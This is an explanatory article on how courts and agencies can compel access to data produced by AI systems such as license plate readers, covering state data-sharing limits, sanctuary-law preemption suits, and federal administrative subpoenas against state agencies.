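# Compelled Access to Data Gathered Under Local AI Rules

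## What local AI rules promise and who can override them

Compelled access is the legal power of a public authority to force someone to hand over information. Courts and police have long used it to obtain letters, ledgers and bank records. It now extends to the data that artificial intelligence (AI) systems collect and produce, much of which comes with conditions. A city may have allowed cameras on its streets on the condition that only its own police would search the recordings, and only for a few weeks after each was made. The city council can bind its own staff to such terms, but that does not settle whether the terms also bind a federal agent, a prosecutor in a neighboring state or a foreign court.

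### The data and the usual safeguards

In the United States the sharpest disputes concern plate readers, camera systems that use image recognition to record passing vehicles. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Legislation and Oversight of Law Enforcement Use of Automated License Plate* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, describes how they work. A camera photographs each vehicle, and an algorithm finds the number plate and converts it into searchable text. The system can also store the vehicle's type, colour and position, along with the date and time. It can compare the plate with a "hot list" of wanted vehicles and alert an officer to a match. Police can search the stored records later to work out where a car has been.

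A plate read is one kind of model output, meaning data that an AI system produces. A face match is another, in which software compares a face in a picture with stored photographs and returns the most likely candidates. Face recognition may also identify people in plate-reader images. Chatbot logs record what users typed and what the model replied, and are usually kept on the servers of the company that runs the chatbot. Other records concern the systems themselves, such as audit logs of who searched a database and reports that companies write when a system fails.

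License plate reading is controversial partly because of its scale. Flock Safety, the largest American provider, reports more than 20 billion reads a month and connections to over 4,800 law enforcement agencies in 49 states (Chatlani, 2026, *Worried about surveillance, some states enact privacy laws and restrict license plate*).

Local rules on such systems mostly limit what officials may use the data for, who else may see it, and how long the holder may keep it. Some also require police to get a judge's approval before they search. At least 28 states have statutes that expressly address plate readers, according to a National Conference of State Legislatures count cited in State of Surveillance's *License Plate Reader Laws by State (2026)* (2026), a privacy website's guide. Connecticut allows agencies to keep the data for 21 days and Arkansas for 150 days, while Alabama's rules have agencies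 keep it for five years. No federal statute deals specifically with police use of plate readers. H.R. 9716, a bill listed by the Congressional Research Service, would require federal agencies to get a warrant from a federal judge before they could see state and local data.

### One state's law

Washington State's plate-reader law took effect on 30 March 2026. *Automated license plate reader bill passes, takes effect immediately* (2026), a notice from the Association of Washington Cities, links the law to fears that federal immigration agencies could get police data in violation of the Keep Washington Working Act. That act is the state's sanctuary law, which limits officials' help with federal immigration enforcement. Cities were also facing numerous public records requests for the data, which raised cost and security concerns.

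The Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Substitute Senate Bill 6002* (2026) bars state and local agencies from using plate readers or their data except for purposes the act lists. Police may check plates against certain government databases. They may also search for a vehicle that an officer judges relevant to an investigation of a car theft, a missing or endangered person, an outstanding warrant or a sufficiently serious crime. Parking and transport agencies may use the readers for narrower purposes. The act forbids any use for immigration investigation or enforcement, and bars agencies from collecting plate data at or immediately around schools, places of worship, courts, food banks and clinics that provide protected health care.

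Agencies must delete most reads within 21 days. Exceptions cover traffic studies (30 days), commercial vehicle enforcement (six months), and reads that police need as evidence or a court has allowed them to keep. Vendors must switch off sharing with unauthorised agencies by default and must block access for federal civil immigration enforcement. An agency that wants privately held reads needs a warrant. Anyone who willfully misuses the system commits a gross misdemeanor, and people injured by a violation can sue.

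The act forbids an agency to share plate data "except as required in a judicial proceeding". It does not define "judicial proceeding", but for "court order", "warrant" and "subpoena" it uses a definition from an older statute, the Washington State Legislature's *Immigration and citizenship status*, which covers only directives that a judge or magistrate has issued. A subpoena signed only by an immigration officer does not meet that definition, but a judge's order to comply with it does, and such an order also seems to fit the exception for judicial proceedings. The act therefore blocks informal access much more firmly than access through a court.

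The act also creates a second body of data by requiring agencies to log every search, including the user's identity, the time, the search terms, the purpose and the case number, and to keep the log for two years. These logs therefore last far longer than most records of a car's location. The act allows the logged search terms to be used only for auditing, not in investigations.

### Who outranks whom

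The Supremacy Clause, in Article VI of the US Constitution, makes the Constitution, the federal statutes that conform to it and the country's treaties "the supreme Law of the Land", and it binds state judges to them. A valid federal law therefore preempts, or overrides, a state or local rule that conflicts with it or falls within a field that federal law fully occupies. A federal agency's request alone does not override a local rule. To force a city to hand over records, the agency needs a law that lets it demand them, and the Constitution limits what such laws can require. For example, under the anticommandeering rule, Congress may not order states to administer a federal programme.

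A national government has the strongest position against a state or city, but only within its legal authority. The Trump administration has tested the limits of that authority. Chatlani reports that it ordered states to hand over personal data from voter rolls, driver's licence records, Medicaid (public health insurance for people on low incomes) and food stamps.

No state outranks another, so a subpoena from a Texas court generally has no force on its own in Connecticut, and anyone who wants records there has to go through a Connecticut court. A state can also tell its police not to help voluntarily. In 2026, Connecticut barred its police from sharing licence plate data with out-of-state agencies that use it to investigate immigration violations (Napack, *New Conn. law bars LE from sharing LPR data for immigration enforcement*). The restrictions began on 1 October, according to a report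 by the state legislature's research office (Chen 2026, *Automated License Plate Reader System Data Privacy Requirements and Breach Notification Laws*). Copies that leave the state are a worry because other states take different positions. Iowa, for example, has agreed to help the federal government reach state driver's licence data through a nationwide police network.

There is usually no higher law of this kind between countries. Under a mutual legal assistance treaty, one government can ask another to collect evidence for it. Or it can directly order a company under its own jurisdiction to hand over data, as the US CLOUD Act of 2018 allows American authorities to do even when the data is stored abroad.

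### The ladder of legal process

Legal process is the general name for the documents with which an authority demands evidence. The recipient is the custodian, the person or body that holds the data, such as a police department or a cloud company. The documents form a rough ladder, on which the higher rungs generally require more proof and more independent approval. In American practice it looks like this:

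| Document | Who signs it | What the authority must show | If the custodian refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request | An official, if anyone | Nothing | The authority has no means of forcing an answer |
| Administrative subpoena | An agency official | Nothing in advance; in court, relevance to an authorised investigation | The agency must ask a court to order compliance |
| Grand jury subpoena | Typically a court clerk, in blank; a prosecutor fills it in | Nothing in advance; a court can cancel an unreasonable demand | A court can punish the refusal as contempt |
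| Court order | A judge | Whatever the governing statute requires | A court can punish the refusal as contempt |
| Warrant | A judge or magistrate | Probable cause, under oath, and a specific description of the target | Officers can usually search for themselves |

Of the ways to seek data, a request is the easiest to refuse or grant. The custodian doesn't have to comply, so a local ban on sharing is fully effective against requests.

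Federal immigration agencies rely heavily on administrative subpoenas. The U.S. District Court for the District of Delaware quotes the statute behind them in an opinion on a subpoena to the state's Department of Labor. The statute lets "any immigration officer" subpoena documents "material and relevant" to enforcing immigration law and ask a federal court for help. Many other agencies have similar powers. Just Security's *No Warrant, No Problem* cites a 2002 Justice Department report that found more than 300 statutes granting them. It also cites a database reviewed by *Wired* of more than 170,000 customs summonses, a type of administrative subpoena, that Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) agents issued between 2016 and August 2022.

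The low standard goes back to *Oklahoma Press v. Walling*, a 1946 Supreme Court case about a publisher's wage records. The Court reasoned that a subpoena intrudes less than a search because the recipient does the searching and can object before handing anything over. Courts therefore enforce a subpoena if the records are relevant to a lawful investigation and the demand is neither overbroad nor unduly burdensome. The Court's reasoning is weaker when, as often happens, the recipient is not the person under investigation. Just Security points out that companies have less incentive than their users to fight for the users' records, and generally have no legal duty to tell users about the subpoena. *The Immigration Subpoena Power*, a *Columbia Law Review* article, argues that this secrecy has shielded immigration subpoenas in particular, including those sent to state and local governments, from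 the scrutiny that other enforcement tactics attract.

A grand jury is a panel of citizens that decides whether to bring criminal charges. Its subpoenas require little more proof than an agency's, but they already carry a court's authority, so a custodian who ignores one immediately risks contempt. The proof required for court orders varies more. Under the Stored Communications Act, the main federal law on records held by communications companies, a judge can order a company to produce certain account records if the government offers specific facts showing reasonable grounds to think them relevant to a criminal investigation. This standard is higher than relevance alone but lower than probable cause.

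Only the highest standard, the one for judicial warrants, comes from the Constitution itself. The Fourth Amendment allows warrants only on "probable cause, supported by Oath or affirmation", and requires them to describe the place to be searched and the things to be seized. The "civil immigration warrants" that federal immigration authorities issue are different, because no judge has to approve them. Washington's statutes define them separately from court orders for this reason.

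The level of legal process required for a license plate search is unsettled. For decades, American courts held that people lose their constitutional privacy in records they voluntarily give to a third party, such as a bank. The Supreme Court began to narrow that doctrine in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), which required a warrant for phone companies' long-term records of a customer's location. It went further in June 2026 in *Chatrie v. United States*. The UNC School of Government's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026) explains that the case concerned only a few hours of location data. *Justices say police access to geofence data falls under Fourth Amendment protection* (Bomboy, 2026) reports that the Court still held that a police request for the data was a search that generally requires a warrant.

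Federal trial judges have since split over whether this reasoning covers plate readers. In October 2026 Judge Sara Hill in Oklahoma threw out evidence from a deputy's warrantless search, which had returned a month of data on one car, with more than fifty sightings across several states. *Oklahoma judge's Flock ruling shows the power of Supreme Court's digital evidence* (Smalley, 2026) reports that courts had until then consistently accepted such searches, because plate readers do not follow a person minute by minute. In November Judge Bill Lewis in Alabama took the older view. *Flock cameras score fourth Amendment win as courts split* (Sanders, 2026) reports that he found Hill's reasoning unpersuasive and relied on precedent that drivers on public roads cannot expect their movements to be private. The two judges disagree on whether a month of sightings by fixed cameras is more like a phone's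 location trail or an officer watching traffic. Both were deciding whether prosecutors could use data that police already had, so neither had to consider a subpoena to an unwilling city.

### Three questions about any demand

Suppose a city runs 50 license plate readers that each record 4,000 vehicles a day, for a total of 200,000 daily reads. The council has barred sharing the data for immigration enforcement. A federal immigration officer wants to know where one car has been.

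How the officer can get the data depends on who holds it and who can search it. If the police department keeps the reads on its own servers, the officer has to ask the department, which must follow the ordinance unless a higher law overrides it. If a vendor stores them, the officer may be able to subpoena the vendor without involving the city. If other police agencies can search the city's reads through a shared network, the officer may only need to ask one of them.

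Which courts can compel disclosure may depend on who holds the data. A federal court can enforce a valid subpoena against the department or the vendor. A court in another state would struggle to compel the department but might well be able to compel a vendor that does business there, and a foreign court might be able to compel a vendor with offices in its country.

If the city has deleted its only copy of a plate read, no order can bring it back, whatever the order's legal authority. The length of the retention period therefore matters a great deal, as does whether a demand to preserve the data arrived before the deletion date. If a detective once searched for the same car, the audit log may still hold the plate number, the date of the search and the reason for it long after the reads have been deleted.

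## Federal laws that forbid states to keep information back

A council's ban on sharing license plate reads with immigration officers protects the data from a mere request, but only while the ban stands. Since February 2025, the Trump administration has asked federal judges to strike down sanctuary laws in more than a dozen states, cities and counties. The suits target the rules that tell officials to withhold records, not the records themselves. If the suits succeeded, a clerk or police officer could share information with immigration agents regardless of what the legislature or council had decided.

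### What the statutes forbid

The administration relies mainly on two sections of immigration law that Congress passed in 1996. Under 8 U.S.C. § 1373(a), a federal, state or local government "may not prohibit, or in any way restrict, any government entity or official" from exchanging with the Immigration and Naturalization Service "information regarding the citizenship or immigration status, lawful or ...". The Department of Homeland Security has since taken over the Service's work. Section 1644 is nearly identical, but it protects only state and local bodies and mentions only the immigration status of "an alien in the United States".

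Neither section requires anyone to share information. A police clerk who knows that a man has overstayed his visa can choose not to report it without violating either section, but a police chief who orders the clerk not to report it violates them, at least as the administration reads them.

The Justice Department's *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025), a brief in the United States' suit over New York's driver records, argues that § 1373(a) expressly protects the sharing of immigration status information and so overrides state laws that forbid it. The department also argues that a state rule that contradicts no particular section is still invalid if it obstructs Congress's goals, and that Congress built immigration enforcement around cooperation with state and local police. It cites *Arizona v. United States* (2012), in which the Supreme Court called consultation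 between federal and state officials "an important feature of the immigration system".

The department also makes a claim that does not depend on § 1373. Under the doctrine of intergovernmental immunity, a state may not regulate the federal government directly or treat it worse than others in a similar position. The department says that a law that shuts out immigration agencies by name does both.

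### Why a ban on bans counts as an order

States defend themselves with the anticommandeering rule, which the Supreme Court developed in three cases, none about immigration. In *New York v. United States* (1992), the Court reviewed a federal law requiring states that failed to arrange for the disposal of radioactive waste either to regulate it as Congress instructed or to take ownership of it. The Court struck down that requirement because the Constitution lets Congress regulate people but not direct a state legislature to regulate them. *Printz v. United States* (1997) extended the rule to individual officers. A federal gun law had required local police chiefs to run background checks on handgun buyers until a national system was ready, and the Court held that Congress could not conscript state officers even for a temporary and fairly mechanical job.

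Both cases involved orders to act, whereas § 1373 is an order not to act. The Supreme Court dealt with that difference in *Murphy v. National Collegiate Athletic Association* (2018), in which New Jersey wanted to legalise sports betting but a federal statute forbade states to authorise it. Defenders of the statute argued that it could not be commandeering because it demanded no action from New Jersey. The Court found this distinction empty, because a federal law that controls which laws a state may pass is a command whether it requires a state law or forbids one. A ban on authorising sports betting and a ban on restricting the sharing of immigration status both take an option away from state legislatures.

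*Murphy* also set a test for preemption. The Supremacy Clause gives Congress no powers; it only settles which of two valid laws prevails. A federal provision can therefore displace state law only if it rests on another constitutional power and is best read as regulating private actors. The federal law that deregulated airlines passes even though it is worded as a prohibition on states, because its effect is to give airlines a right to set their own fares. In 2021 the federal appeals court for the Third Circuit, which covers New Jersey and Pennsylvania, held that Section 1373 cannot preempt state law because it gives no private person a right or a duty.

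The anticommandeering rule protects cities only against the federal government. A state may order its own cities to cooperate with immigration enforcement, as Texas did in 2017, and the cities cannot use the rule to challenge such an order.

### Minnesota's driver records

Chief Judge Eric Tostrud applied these precedents to a detailed set of data rules in *United States of America v. State of Minnesota*, which the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota decided on 20 July 2026. Minnesota issues some driving licences that federal agencies do not accept as identification. The administration alleged that these "noncompliant" licences go to applicants who do not prove that they are lawfully in the country. If so, a list of the holders would give immigration officers useful leads.

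The administration challenged four state provisions. The first requires anyone who asks the state for data on these drivers to certify that they will not use it for civil immigration enforcement or pass it to an agency that mainly enforces immigration law. The second lets the licensing department give other government bodies data that does not concern immigration status, but only on the same terms. The third bars the department from giving any data on these drivers to a federal agency that mainly enforces immigration law without a warrant or order for the data signed by a state or federal judge. The fourth requires subscribers to the state's driver and vehicle records to audit their own use of the data every year.

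The same suit challenged ordinances in Minneapolis and St Paul, a county sheriff's refusal to hold prisoners for immigration officers, and a state attorney general's opinion that such detention was unlawful. Tostrud dismissed the challenge to the opinion because it was not binding, so the administration could not show that the opinion had caused any harm. He rejected the other claims on the merits.

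Courts usually presume that Congress did not mean to displace the states' ordinary powers. The judge set that presumption aside because immigration is a federal subject. This favoured the administration, but he still found two separate reasons why §§ 1373 and 1644 could not preempt Minnesota's statutes. First, under *Murphy*, a preemptive law must regulate private actors, and neither section does. Second, as the administration read them, the sections would commandeer the state by stopping it from passing its own limits on sharing information.

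He described the practical consequences. Minnesota could no longer control how much working time its employees spent helping federal agents. Voters would find it harder to hold their representatives to account for a policy the representatives could not change. Quoting a 2020 appeals court ruling about Chicago, he said the decision whether to cooperate would pass "from local policymakers to line-level employees". This last point matters a good deal for databases, because one employee with a login can release data that the legislature has voted to protect.

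Tostrud held that the two sections could not override Minnesota's laws and that the administration's reading of them would be unconstitutional. He did not need to strike them down, which leaves open whether they could still have some effect elsewhere, for instance as a condition that a state accepts in return for a grant.

For the ordinances and the sheriff's policy, the administration relied on its obstruction argument. Tostrud replied that the federal provisions it cited make cooperation optional. A state or city may sign an agreement to let its officers do immigration work, and may honour a request to hold a prisoner. He quoted the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for the western states, which wrote in 2019 that "refusing to help is not the same as impeding".

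The immunity claim also failed. Tostrud compared Minnesota's rules with measures that courts had struck down for interfering with federal work. In 2022 the Supreme Court rejected a Washington State law that made it easier for workers on a federal nuclear site, and only for them, to win compensation at federal expense. In 2024 the Ninth Circuit rejected an order by King County, Washington, that kept airport contractors from servicing immigration charter flights. Those measures regulated the federal government or its contractors, whereas Minnesota's provisions governed how Minnesota officials handled the state's files. The audit rule did apply to outsiders, but the administration had not alleged that it subscribed to the service.

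He also found no discrimination. The certification rule applies to every requester, including private companies, and the administration had not named anyone in a similar position who was treated better. In a footnote, he imagined a county road that leads only to a federal detention centre. The county could not set a 10-mile-an-hour limit for federal vehicles while letting everyone else drive at 60, but if a flood destroyed the road, a decision not to rebuild it would hardly be discrimination. More fundamentally, he reasoned that if declining to help counted as discrimination, the immunity doctrine would compel the assistance that the anticommandeering rule allows states to withhold.

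The doctrine does limit states that try to control federal officers. *Federal Litigation Between the U.S. Government and Sanctuary Jurisdictions*, a case tracker kept by the Immigrant Legal Resource Center, records that in April 2026 the Ninth Circuit blocked California from making plain-clothes federal officers display identification. Judges also blocked rules on federal officers' face coverings in Virginia and Philadelphia. A state may restrict its own plate readers, but it would probably meet the same objection if it tried to regulate those that a federal agency owns and runs.

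### Illinois, New York and Colorado

Three earlier rulings reached the same result for somewhat different reasons. Judge Lindsay Jenkins dismissed the suit against Illinois, Chicago and Cook County on 25 July 2025. Her case was the hardest for the defendants on the text, because one provision of Chicago's ordinance directly restricted the sharing of citizenship and immigration status. She therefore could not uphold that provision on the ground that it covered some other kind of information. She held that §§ 1373 and 1644 could not preempt anything because they regulate governments, not private actors.

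Jenkins also rejected the obstruction argument, finding that collaboration under federal immigration law is "permissive, not mandatory", as quoted in Reason's *Federal Court Rejects Trump Lawsuit Challenging Illinois Sanctuary Policies*. Jhaveri, Price and Arun (2025) report in *United States v. State of Illinois* that she doubted any fair comparison existed for the discrimination claim, because the administration had conceded that only the federal government enforces civil immigration law. She said accepting the immunity claims would provide "an end-run around the Tenth Amendment", according to Bloomberg Government's *Chicago Wins Dismissal of Trump Suit Over Sanctuary City Policy* (2025).

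New York's case is closer to the problem of stored data. Its Green Light Law of 2019 lets residents get a driving licence whatever their immigration status. The motor vehicle department may give records to an agency that mainly enforces immigration law only under a court order or judicial warrant. It must tell a driver within three days that such an agency has asked about them, and anyone with access to the records must certify that they will not use them for civil immigration purposes. The United States complained that recipients also have to keep records of their use for five years and that violations can be felonies.

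Judge Anne Nardacci dismissed the suit on 23 December 2025, largely because of what the law does not cover. According to ILRC, she noted that the law stops state officials from asking applicants for a standard licence about their status, and she rejected the administration's claim that § 1373 extends to everything relating to status. Bloomberg Government's *New York's 'Green Light Law' Survives Constitutional Challenge* (2025) quotes her as writing that the provisions "directly regulate the dissemination of New York State's DMV information by state officials". She also relied on the law's exceptions, and Fox News quotes her observation that the information "remains available to federal immigration authorities" through a judge.

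In Colorado, Judge Gordon Gallagher focused on resources when he considered laws that limited the collection and disclosure of personal information, detention for immigration purposes and federal agents' access to jails. He wrote on 31 March 2026 that a federal victory would let Congress "conscript Colorado and Denver resources" (Bloomberg Government, *Colorado Sanctuary Laws Survive Trump Administration Challenge*, 2026). That reasoning applies more clearly to jail space or officers' time than to a database, where answering a query may take almost no resources. For data, the stronger argument is the state's right to decide what its employees may disclose.

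The administration has appealed all four rulings, and ILRC lists no appellate decision in any of them.

| State | Ruling under appeal | Appeals court | Appeal begun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois | 25 July 2025 | Seventh Circuit, No. 25-2904 | October 2025 |
| New York | 23 December 2025 | Second Circuit, No. 26-387 | 20 February 2026 |
| Colorado | 31 March 2026 | Tenth Circuit, No. 26-1214 | Late May or early June 2026 |
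| Minnesota | 20 July 2026 | Eighth Circuit, No. 26-2905 | 18 September 2026 |

Trial judges elsewhere have mostly agreed with these four. They dismissed suits against Los Angeles in June 2026 (Xinhua, *U.S. court dismisses Trump administration lawsuit over Los Angeles sanctuary city policy*, 2026) and against Rochester, New York, in September. In *Trump Loses Two More Sanctuary City Cases* (2026), Ilya Somin, a law professor who defends sanctuary policies, reports a rare federal win, but it rested on the Contracts Clause, which restrains states from undoing existing contracts, not on § 1373.

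### The federal case at its strongest

The administration's best precedents come from the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York, Connecticut and Vermont. In the late 1990s New York City had an executive order that generally barred its employees from reporting immigrants to federal authorities. After Congress passed §§ 1373 and 1644, the city sued, and in *City of New York v. United States* (1999) the Second Circuit upheld both sections.

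The federal case still rests mainly on the court's reasoning. The waste law required legislatures to legislate and the gun law required police chiefs to run checks, but § 1373 gives no state employee a task. It protects communication between an official who is willing to share information and an agency that wants it. On this view, the Tenth Amendment allows a state to decline to help with a federal programme but does not entitle it to stop its employees from helping voluntarily.

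The administration made a version of this argument in its suit against New York City, saying it wanted only to remove "obstacles" to enforcement. Judge Reyes rejected it on 15 October 2026, although he sat within the Second Circuit. *Trump Loses Another Sanctuary City Case* (Somin, 2026) quotes him as calling the line between compelling help and forbidding limits on help a "false distinction". Without its laws, the city would have to let its staff spend public time and property on immigration work. This was an additional ground for his decision, as he had already found that the administration lacked standing and that federal law did not preempt the city's rules.

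I think the reply is persuasive when an official knows something only through the job. Employers, including private companies, normally decide what staff may do with their files, and a police database is the city's record, not the officer's private knowledge. The federal argument is stronger when an official speaks from personal observation, but few disputes about AI-generated data involve that.

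*Printz* gave the administration another argument. The Court said there that it was not deciding whether Congress may require states merely to provide information, as opposed to helping run a federal programme. If Congress can sometimes require a state to report facts, the argument goes, it can surely take the milder step of protecting officials who report them voluntarily. *Murphy* did not settle whether Congress can require reporting, but it makes the milder step harder to defend, because § 1373 controls which laws a state may pass, and *Murphy* forbids Congress to do that.

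The administration also cites *Reno v. Condon* (2000), the Supreme Court case closest to the subject of state databases. Congress had restricted what state motor vehicle departments may disclose about drivers, and South Carolina objected that compliance would take staff time and effort. The Court unanimously upheld the federal law, reasoning that it regulated states as owners of databases and did not require them to regulate their own citizens. If Congress may forbid a state to release driver records, it is unclear why it could not also forbid a state to withhold them.

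*Murphy* explained *Reno* as a case about even-handed regulation. The driver privacy law also binds private businesses that obtain and resell the records, whereas §§ 1373 and 1644 bind only governments. This reading has a drawback for the states, because it suggests that Congress could reach their data by placing the same duty on every holder of such data, public or private.

The Second Circuit returned to § 1373 in *New York v. Department of Justice* (2020), when it allowed the department to make compliance a condition of police grants. The United States argues that this decision and the 1999 one together rule out New York's defence. New Jersey (2026), in a brief for New York joined by 17 other states and the District of Columbia, replies that *Murphy* effectively overruled the 1999 decision and that the 2020 ruling concerned only money that a state was free to turn down. The Seventh Circuit,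 by contrast, ruled against the police grant conditions in 2020, and ILRC reports permanent injunctions in 2025 against immigration conditions on transport and disaster funds. The government dropped its appeals in both 2025 cases.

New Jersey has the stronger argument about *Murphy*, but the Second Circuit may not need to decide that question. It could uphold the Green Light Law on Nardacci's narrower ground, that the law does not restrict information about immigration status.

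### What counts as information "regarding" status

If § 1373 were enforceable, its reach would depend on the word "regarding," which the administration reads broadly. Its New York brief cites a 2018 bankruptcy case in which the Supreme Court read the similar word "respecting" broadly. The brief also cites noncitizens' federal duty to report a change of address, apparently to show that an address can bear on immigration status, since failing to report a change can be a ground for deportation.

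Most courts have read the phrase narrowly. In 2019 the Ninth Circuit considered a California law that limits what police may tell immigration authorities about people's release dates and home and work addresses. It decided that the phrase is "naturally understood as a reference to a person's legal classification under federal law". New Jersey applies the same reading to the telephone numbers, birthplaces and employers in New York's driver files. These details might help an agent find someone or form a suspicion, but they are not the person's status.

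A plate read is even less directly about immigration status than an address or a release date. It records that a vehicle passed a camera at a certain time and does not show who was driving. On the narrow reading, it falls outside § 1373. To cover plate reads, the administration would have to argue that information regards a person's status whenever it helps to locate someone whose status is in question. That argument would also cover library records and water bills. None of the four suits concerned plate reads, so this conclusion rests on analogy with the rulings on addresses and release dates. A match against a hot list that labels the owner an immigration violator would be a harder case, because the label describes the person's status.

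The administration had a chance to test the point in May 2026, when it sued Connecticut over an act whose title covers the use and retention of plate-reader data. But the challenged provisions that ILRC describes concern federal officers' use of force, face coverings and identification, not the plate data.

Drafters can also avoid the dispute by writing an exception for § 1373 into the local rule. Boston did so, and in May 2026 a judge found that the information-sharing limits in its ordinance did not conflict with either federal section. Under such an exception, however, an official who knows someone's immigration status remains free to pass it on.

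### When the federal government brings a subpoena

These rulings protect a state's refusal to volunteer information. None of the four suits asked a judge to enforce a subpoena, and the driver-data laws in Minnesota and New York expressly make an exception for a judge's order. Minnesota's exception, like the one in Washington's plate-reader law, covers an immigration officer's subpoena only if a judge has ordered compliance with it.

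Section 1373 fails *Murphy*'s test because it applies only to governments. The immigration subpoena statute also applies to private employers and landlords, so it looks more like the driver privacy law that the Court upheld in *Reno*. A state might still object that being made to search its files on behalf of federal agents is commandeering. Tostrud had no subpoena before him and did not decide whether that objection would succeed.

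## Subpoenas served on state and local agencies

A state that wins the right not to volunteer its records can still receive a subpoena for them, and federal judges have been much less sympathetic to states that resist subpoenas. The leading cases involve wage reports and prescription records, not license plate reads or other model output. But the test judges apply does not depend on the kind of record, so these cases are a fair guide to what would happen if a police department refused to produce a month of plate reads.

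### Thirty wage reports in Delaware

American employers must tell a state agency every quarter whom they employ, with each worker's Social Security number and pay. States use the reports to check who qualifies for unemployment and other benefits. On 7 April 2025 Homeland Security Investigations (HSI), the investigative branch of ICE, sent Delaware's Department of Labor an administrative subpoena for the thirty reports that fifteen named businesses had filed for the last two quarters of 2024, and gave it eleven days to respond. HSI wanted to follow up tips that the businesses employed people without permission to work. The tips were anonymous and several of the businesses had Spanish-sounding names, according to Delaware News' *Delaware Leaders Respond to Third Circuit's Order* (2026), a state press release.

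The Delaware Department of Labor had answered earlier subpoenas like this one, and had kept them secret when Homeland Security Investigations (HSI) asked, but it did not respond to this one. The U.S. District Court for the District of Delaware's opinion in *United States of America v. Delaware Department of Labor* (2026) describes what followed. In June 2025 the US attorney's office, which represents the federal government in the local federal court, wrote to the state's labor secretary threatening to sue, and received no reply. On 31 July the office asked the court to enforce the subpoena. The next day Chief Judge Colm Connolly ordered the department to appear five days later and explain why he should not. The department contested the request, both sides agreed to a slow timetable, and Connolly did not rule until 13 April 2026, a year after HSI had served the subpoena. An administrative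 subpoena carries no penalty of its own, so only his order exposed the department to punishment for contempt.

Connolly described his review as strictly limited. The government must first show five things, and he found that it had shown all five.

| What the government must show | What happened in Delaware |
|---|---|
| Its investigation has a legitimate purpose | Federal law bans knowingly hiring unauthorised workers, and HSI may investigate violations |
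| The records are relevant to such an investigation | Agents could check Social Security numbers, compare reported staff with the number of workers they saw, and avoid alerting the employers |
| It does not already have the records | Delaware did not dispute this |
| It followed the statute's procedure | Delaware mentioned a blank box on the form, but only in a footnote, which was not enough to raise the point |
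| The demand is not unreasonably broad or burdensome | The department had more than 400 employees to find thirty recent documents |

The relevance requirement is loose. Delaware objected that the government had not connected the fifteen businesses to the tips. Connolly answered that it did not have to, because an agency may investigate on "mere suspicion", or to satisfy itself that nobody is breaking the law. He had to enforce the subpoena unless the reports were plainly irrelevant to any lawful purpose of the agency. An immigration agent who wanted a car's plate reads could probably meet that standard with a short sworn statement that the driver was under investigation and that the reads would help find him.

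Delaware's most ambitious argument was that disclosure would harm the state's own work. The department said that if employers knew immigration agents could read their wage reports, they would stop filing them and stop paying unemployment tax, and the fund that pays benefits might run out of money. Connolly found no evidence for this. Filing is compulsory, the form includes a warning that other government bodies may use the information, and the public knew of the subpoena only because the state had resisted it. He also calculated from the state's figures that if every employer stopped paying for a year, the fund could still cover about 91 percent of expected benefits.

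The department's silence also counted against it. It had complained that the subpoena lacked the federal identification numbers of most of the businesses, but its lawyer conceded at the hearing that the department would not comply even if it had them. Courts expect a recipient who claims that a subpoena is too burdensome to have first tried to negotiate easier terms. A city that ignores a subpoena because nothing happens immediately may lose that objection, which is its best practical one.

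Once the government has made its five-part showing, the recipient can defeat the subpoena only by proving that enforcement would abuse the court's process, a burden the Supreme Court has called "a heavy one". Delaware said that the subpoena served "an intense agenda of immigration enforcement", which Connolly dismissed as a political argument. Its remaining objection was that the law required it to keep the reports confidential.

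### Why state confidentiality laws give way

Federal rules require states to keep wage reports confidential, and Delaware had passed laws to carry out those rules. But the same rules let a state agency give the reports to an official with subpoena power, even if the official has not yet issued a subpoena. Delaware pointed out that the rules permit this but do not require it. Connolly wrote that the questions were "not close calls". He replied that the duty to disclose came from the subpoena, and that nothing in the confidentiality rules limited it.

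He then held that if any Delaware law forbade compliance, the immigration subpoena statute preempted it. Congress had given officers broad power to demand documents, and a state law that blocked this power would frustrate Congress's purpose. In the Delaware case this holding was nearly a backup ground, because the federal confidentiality rules already contained an exception for subpoenas. No similar federal rule covers plate reads, so a dispute over them would depend much more heavily on preemption.

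Connolly cited earlier decisions that reached the same result. In 1989, a court held that an Iowa law could not stop a hospital from complying with a subpoena from the federal health department. In 2018, a court held that the privacy right in Florida's constitution could not keep bank records from the tax authorities.

The closest precedent for local data rules is *Oregon Prescription Drug Monitoring Program v. DEA*, which the Ninth Circuit decided in 2017. Many states keep a database of the controlled drugs that pharmacies dispense, mainly to help doctors spot patients who collect prescriptions from several sources. Oregon's law barred the program from giving the records to the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) without a court order. The Ninth Circuit held that federal drug law preempted this condition because it placed on the DEA "the initial burden of requiring a court order". In *U.S.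 Department of Justice v. Jonas* (2022), the First Circuit, which covers most of New England, enforced a DEA subpoena to the manager of New Hampshire's equivalent database, even though state law required a court order based on probable cause. The court also rejected a Fourth Amendment objection.

Washington is in the Ninth Circuit, and its plate-reader law similarly recognises a subpoena only if a judge or magistrate issued it. The Oregon decision interpreted drug law, so it does not directly govern an immigration subpoena. But under the immigration statute, too, an officer issues the demand and a court enforces it. A federal lawyer would argue that Washington may not require a judge's involvement earlier than Congress did.

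The Oregon rule changes less in practice than it might seem to, because the agency still cannot punish a refusal until a judge has ordered compliance. A state that declines to answer can therefore still be heard in court. The rule matters more to officials who want to comply, because a preempted state law cannot make compliance unlawful.

Connolly's opinion on preemption is a trial judge's ruling, which other judges may find persuasive but need not follow. Delaware appealed, but the Third Circuit never decided whether the order was right. On 12 May 2026 it paused the order while it considered a longer delay (Bloomberg Law's *Delaware Can for Now Refuse DHS Employer Data Ask, 3rd Cir. Says*), which it refused on 27 May. The state handed over the records the next day, and on 11 June the court dismissed the appeal as moot at the state's request (Bloomberg Law's *Third Circuit Dismisses Delaware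 Appeal in DHS Records Clash* (2026)). Connolly's opinion also does not address any argument under the Tenth Amendment, the source of the anticommandeering rule.

### Subpoenas that never reach a judge

Most immigration subpoenas never come before a judge, so court decisions are a poor guide to how often the government uses them. The fullest evidence is in *The Immigration Subpoena Power* by Lindsay Nash, a professor at Cardozo School of Law. She collected thousands of subpoenas, drawing on records that ICE had not previously disclosed, and sorted them by recipient. The recipients include state and local governments, schools, employers and technology companies. Nash concludes that ICE uses the subpoenas to get past sanctuary laws and make unwilling states and cities help with arrests and deportations. She adds that ICE relies more on local governments' information now that many local police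 forces refuse to detain people for it.
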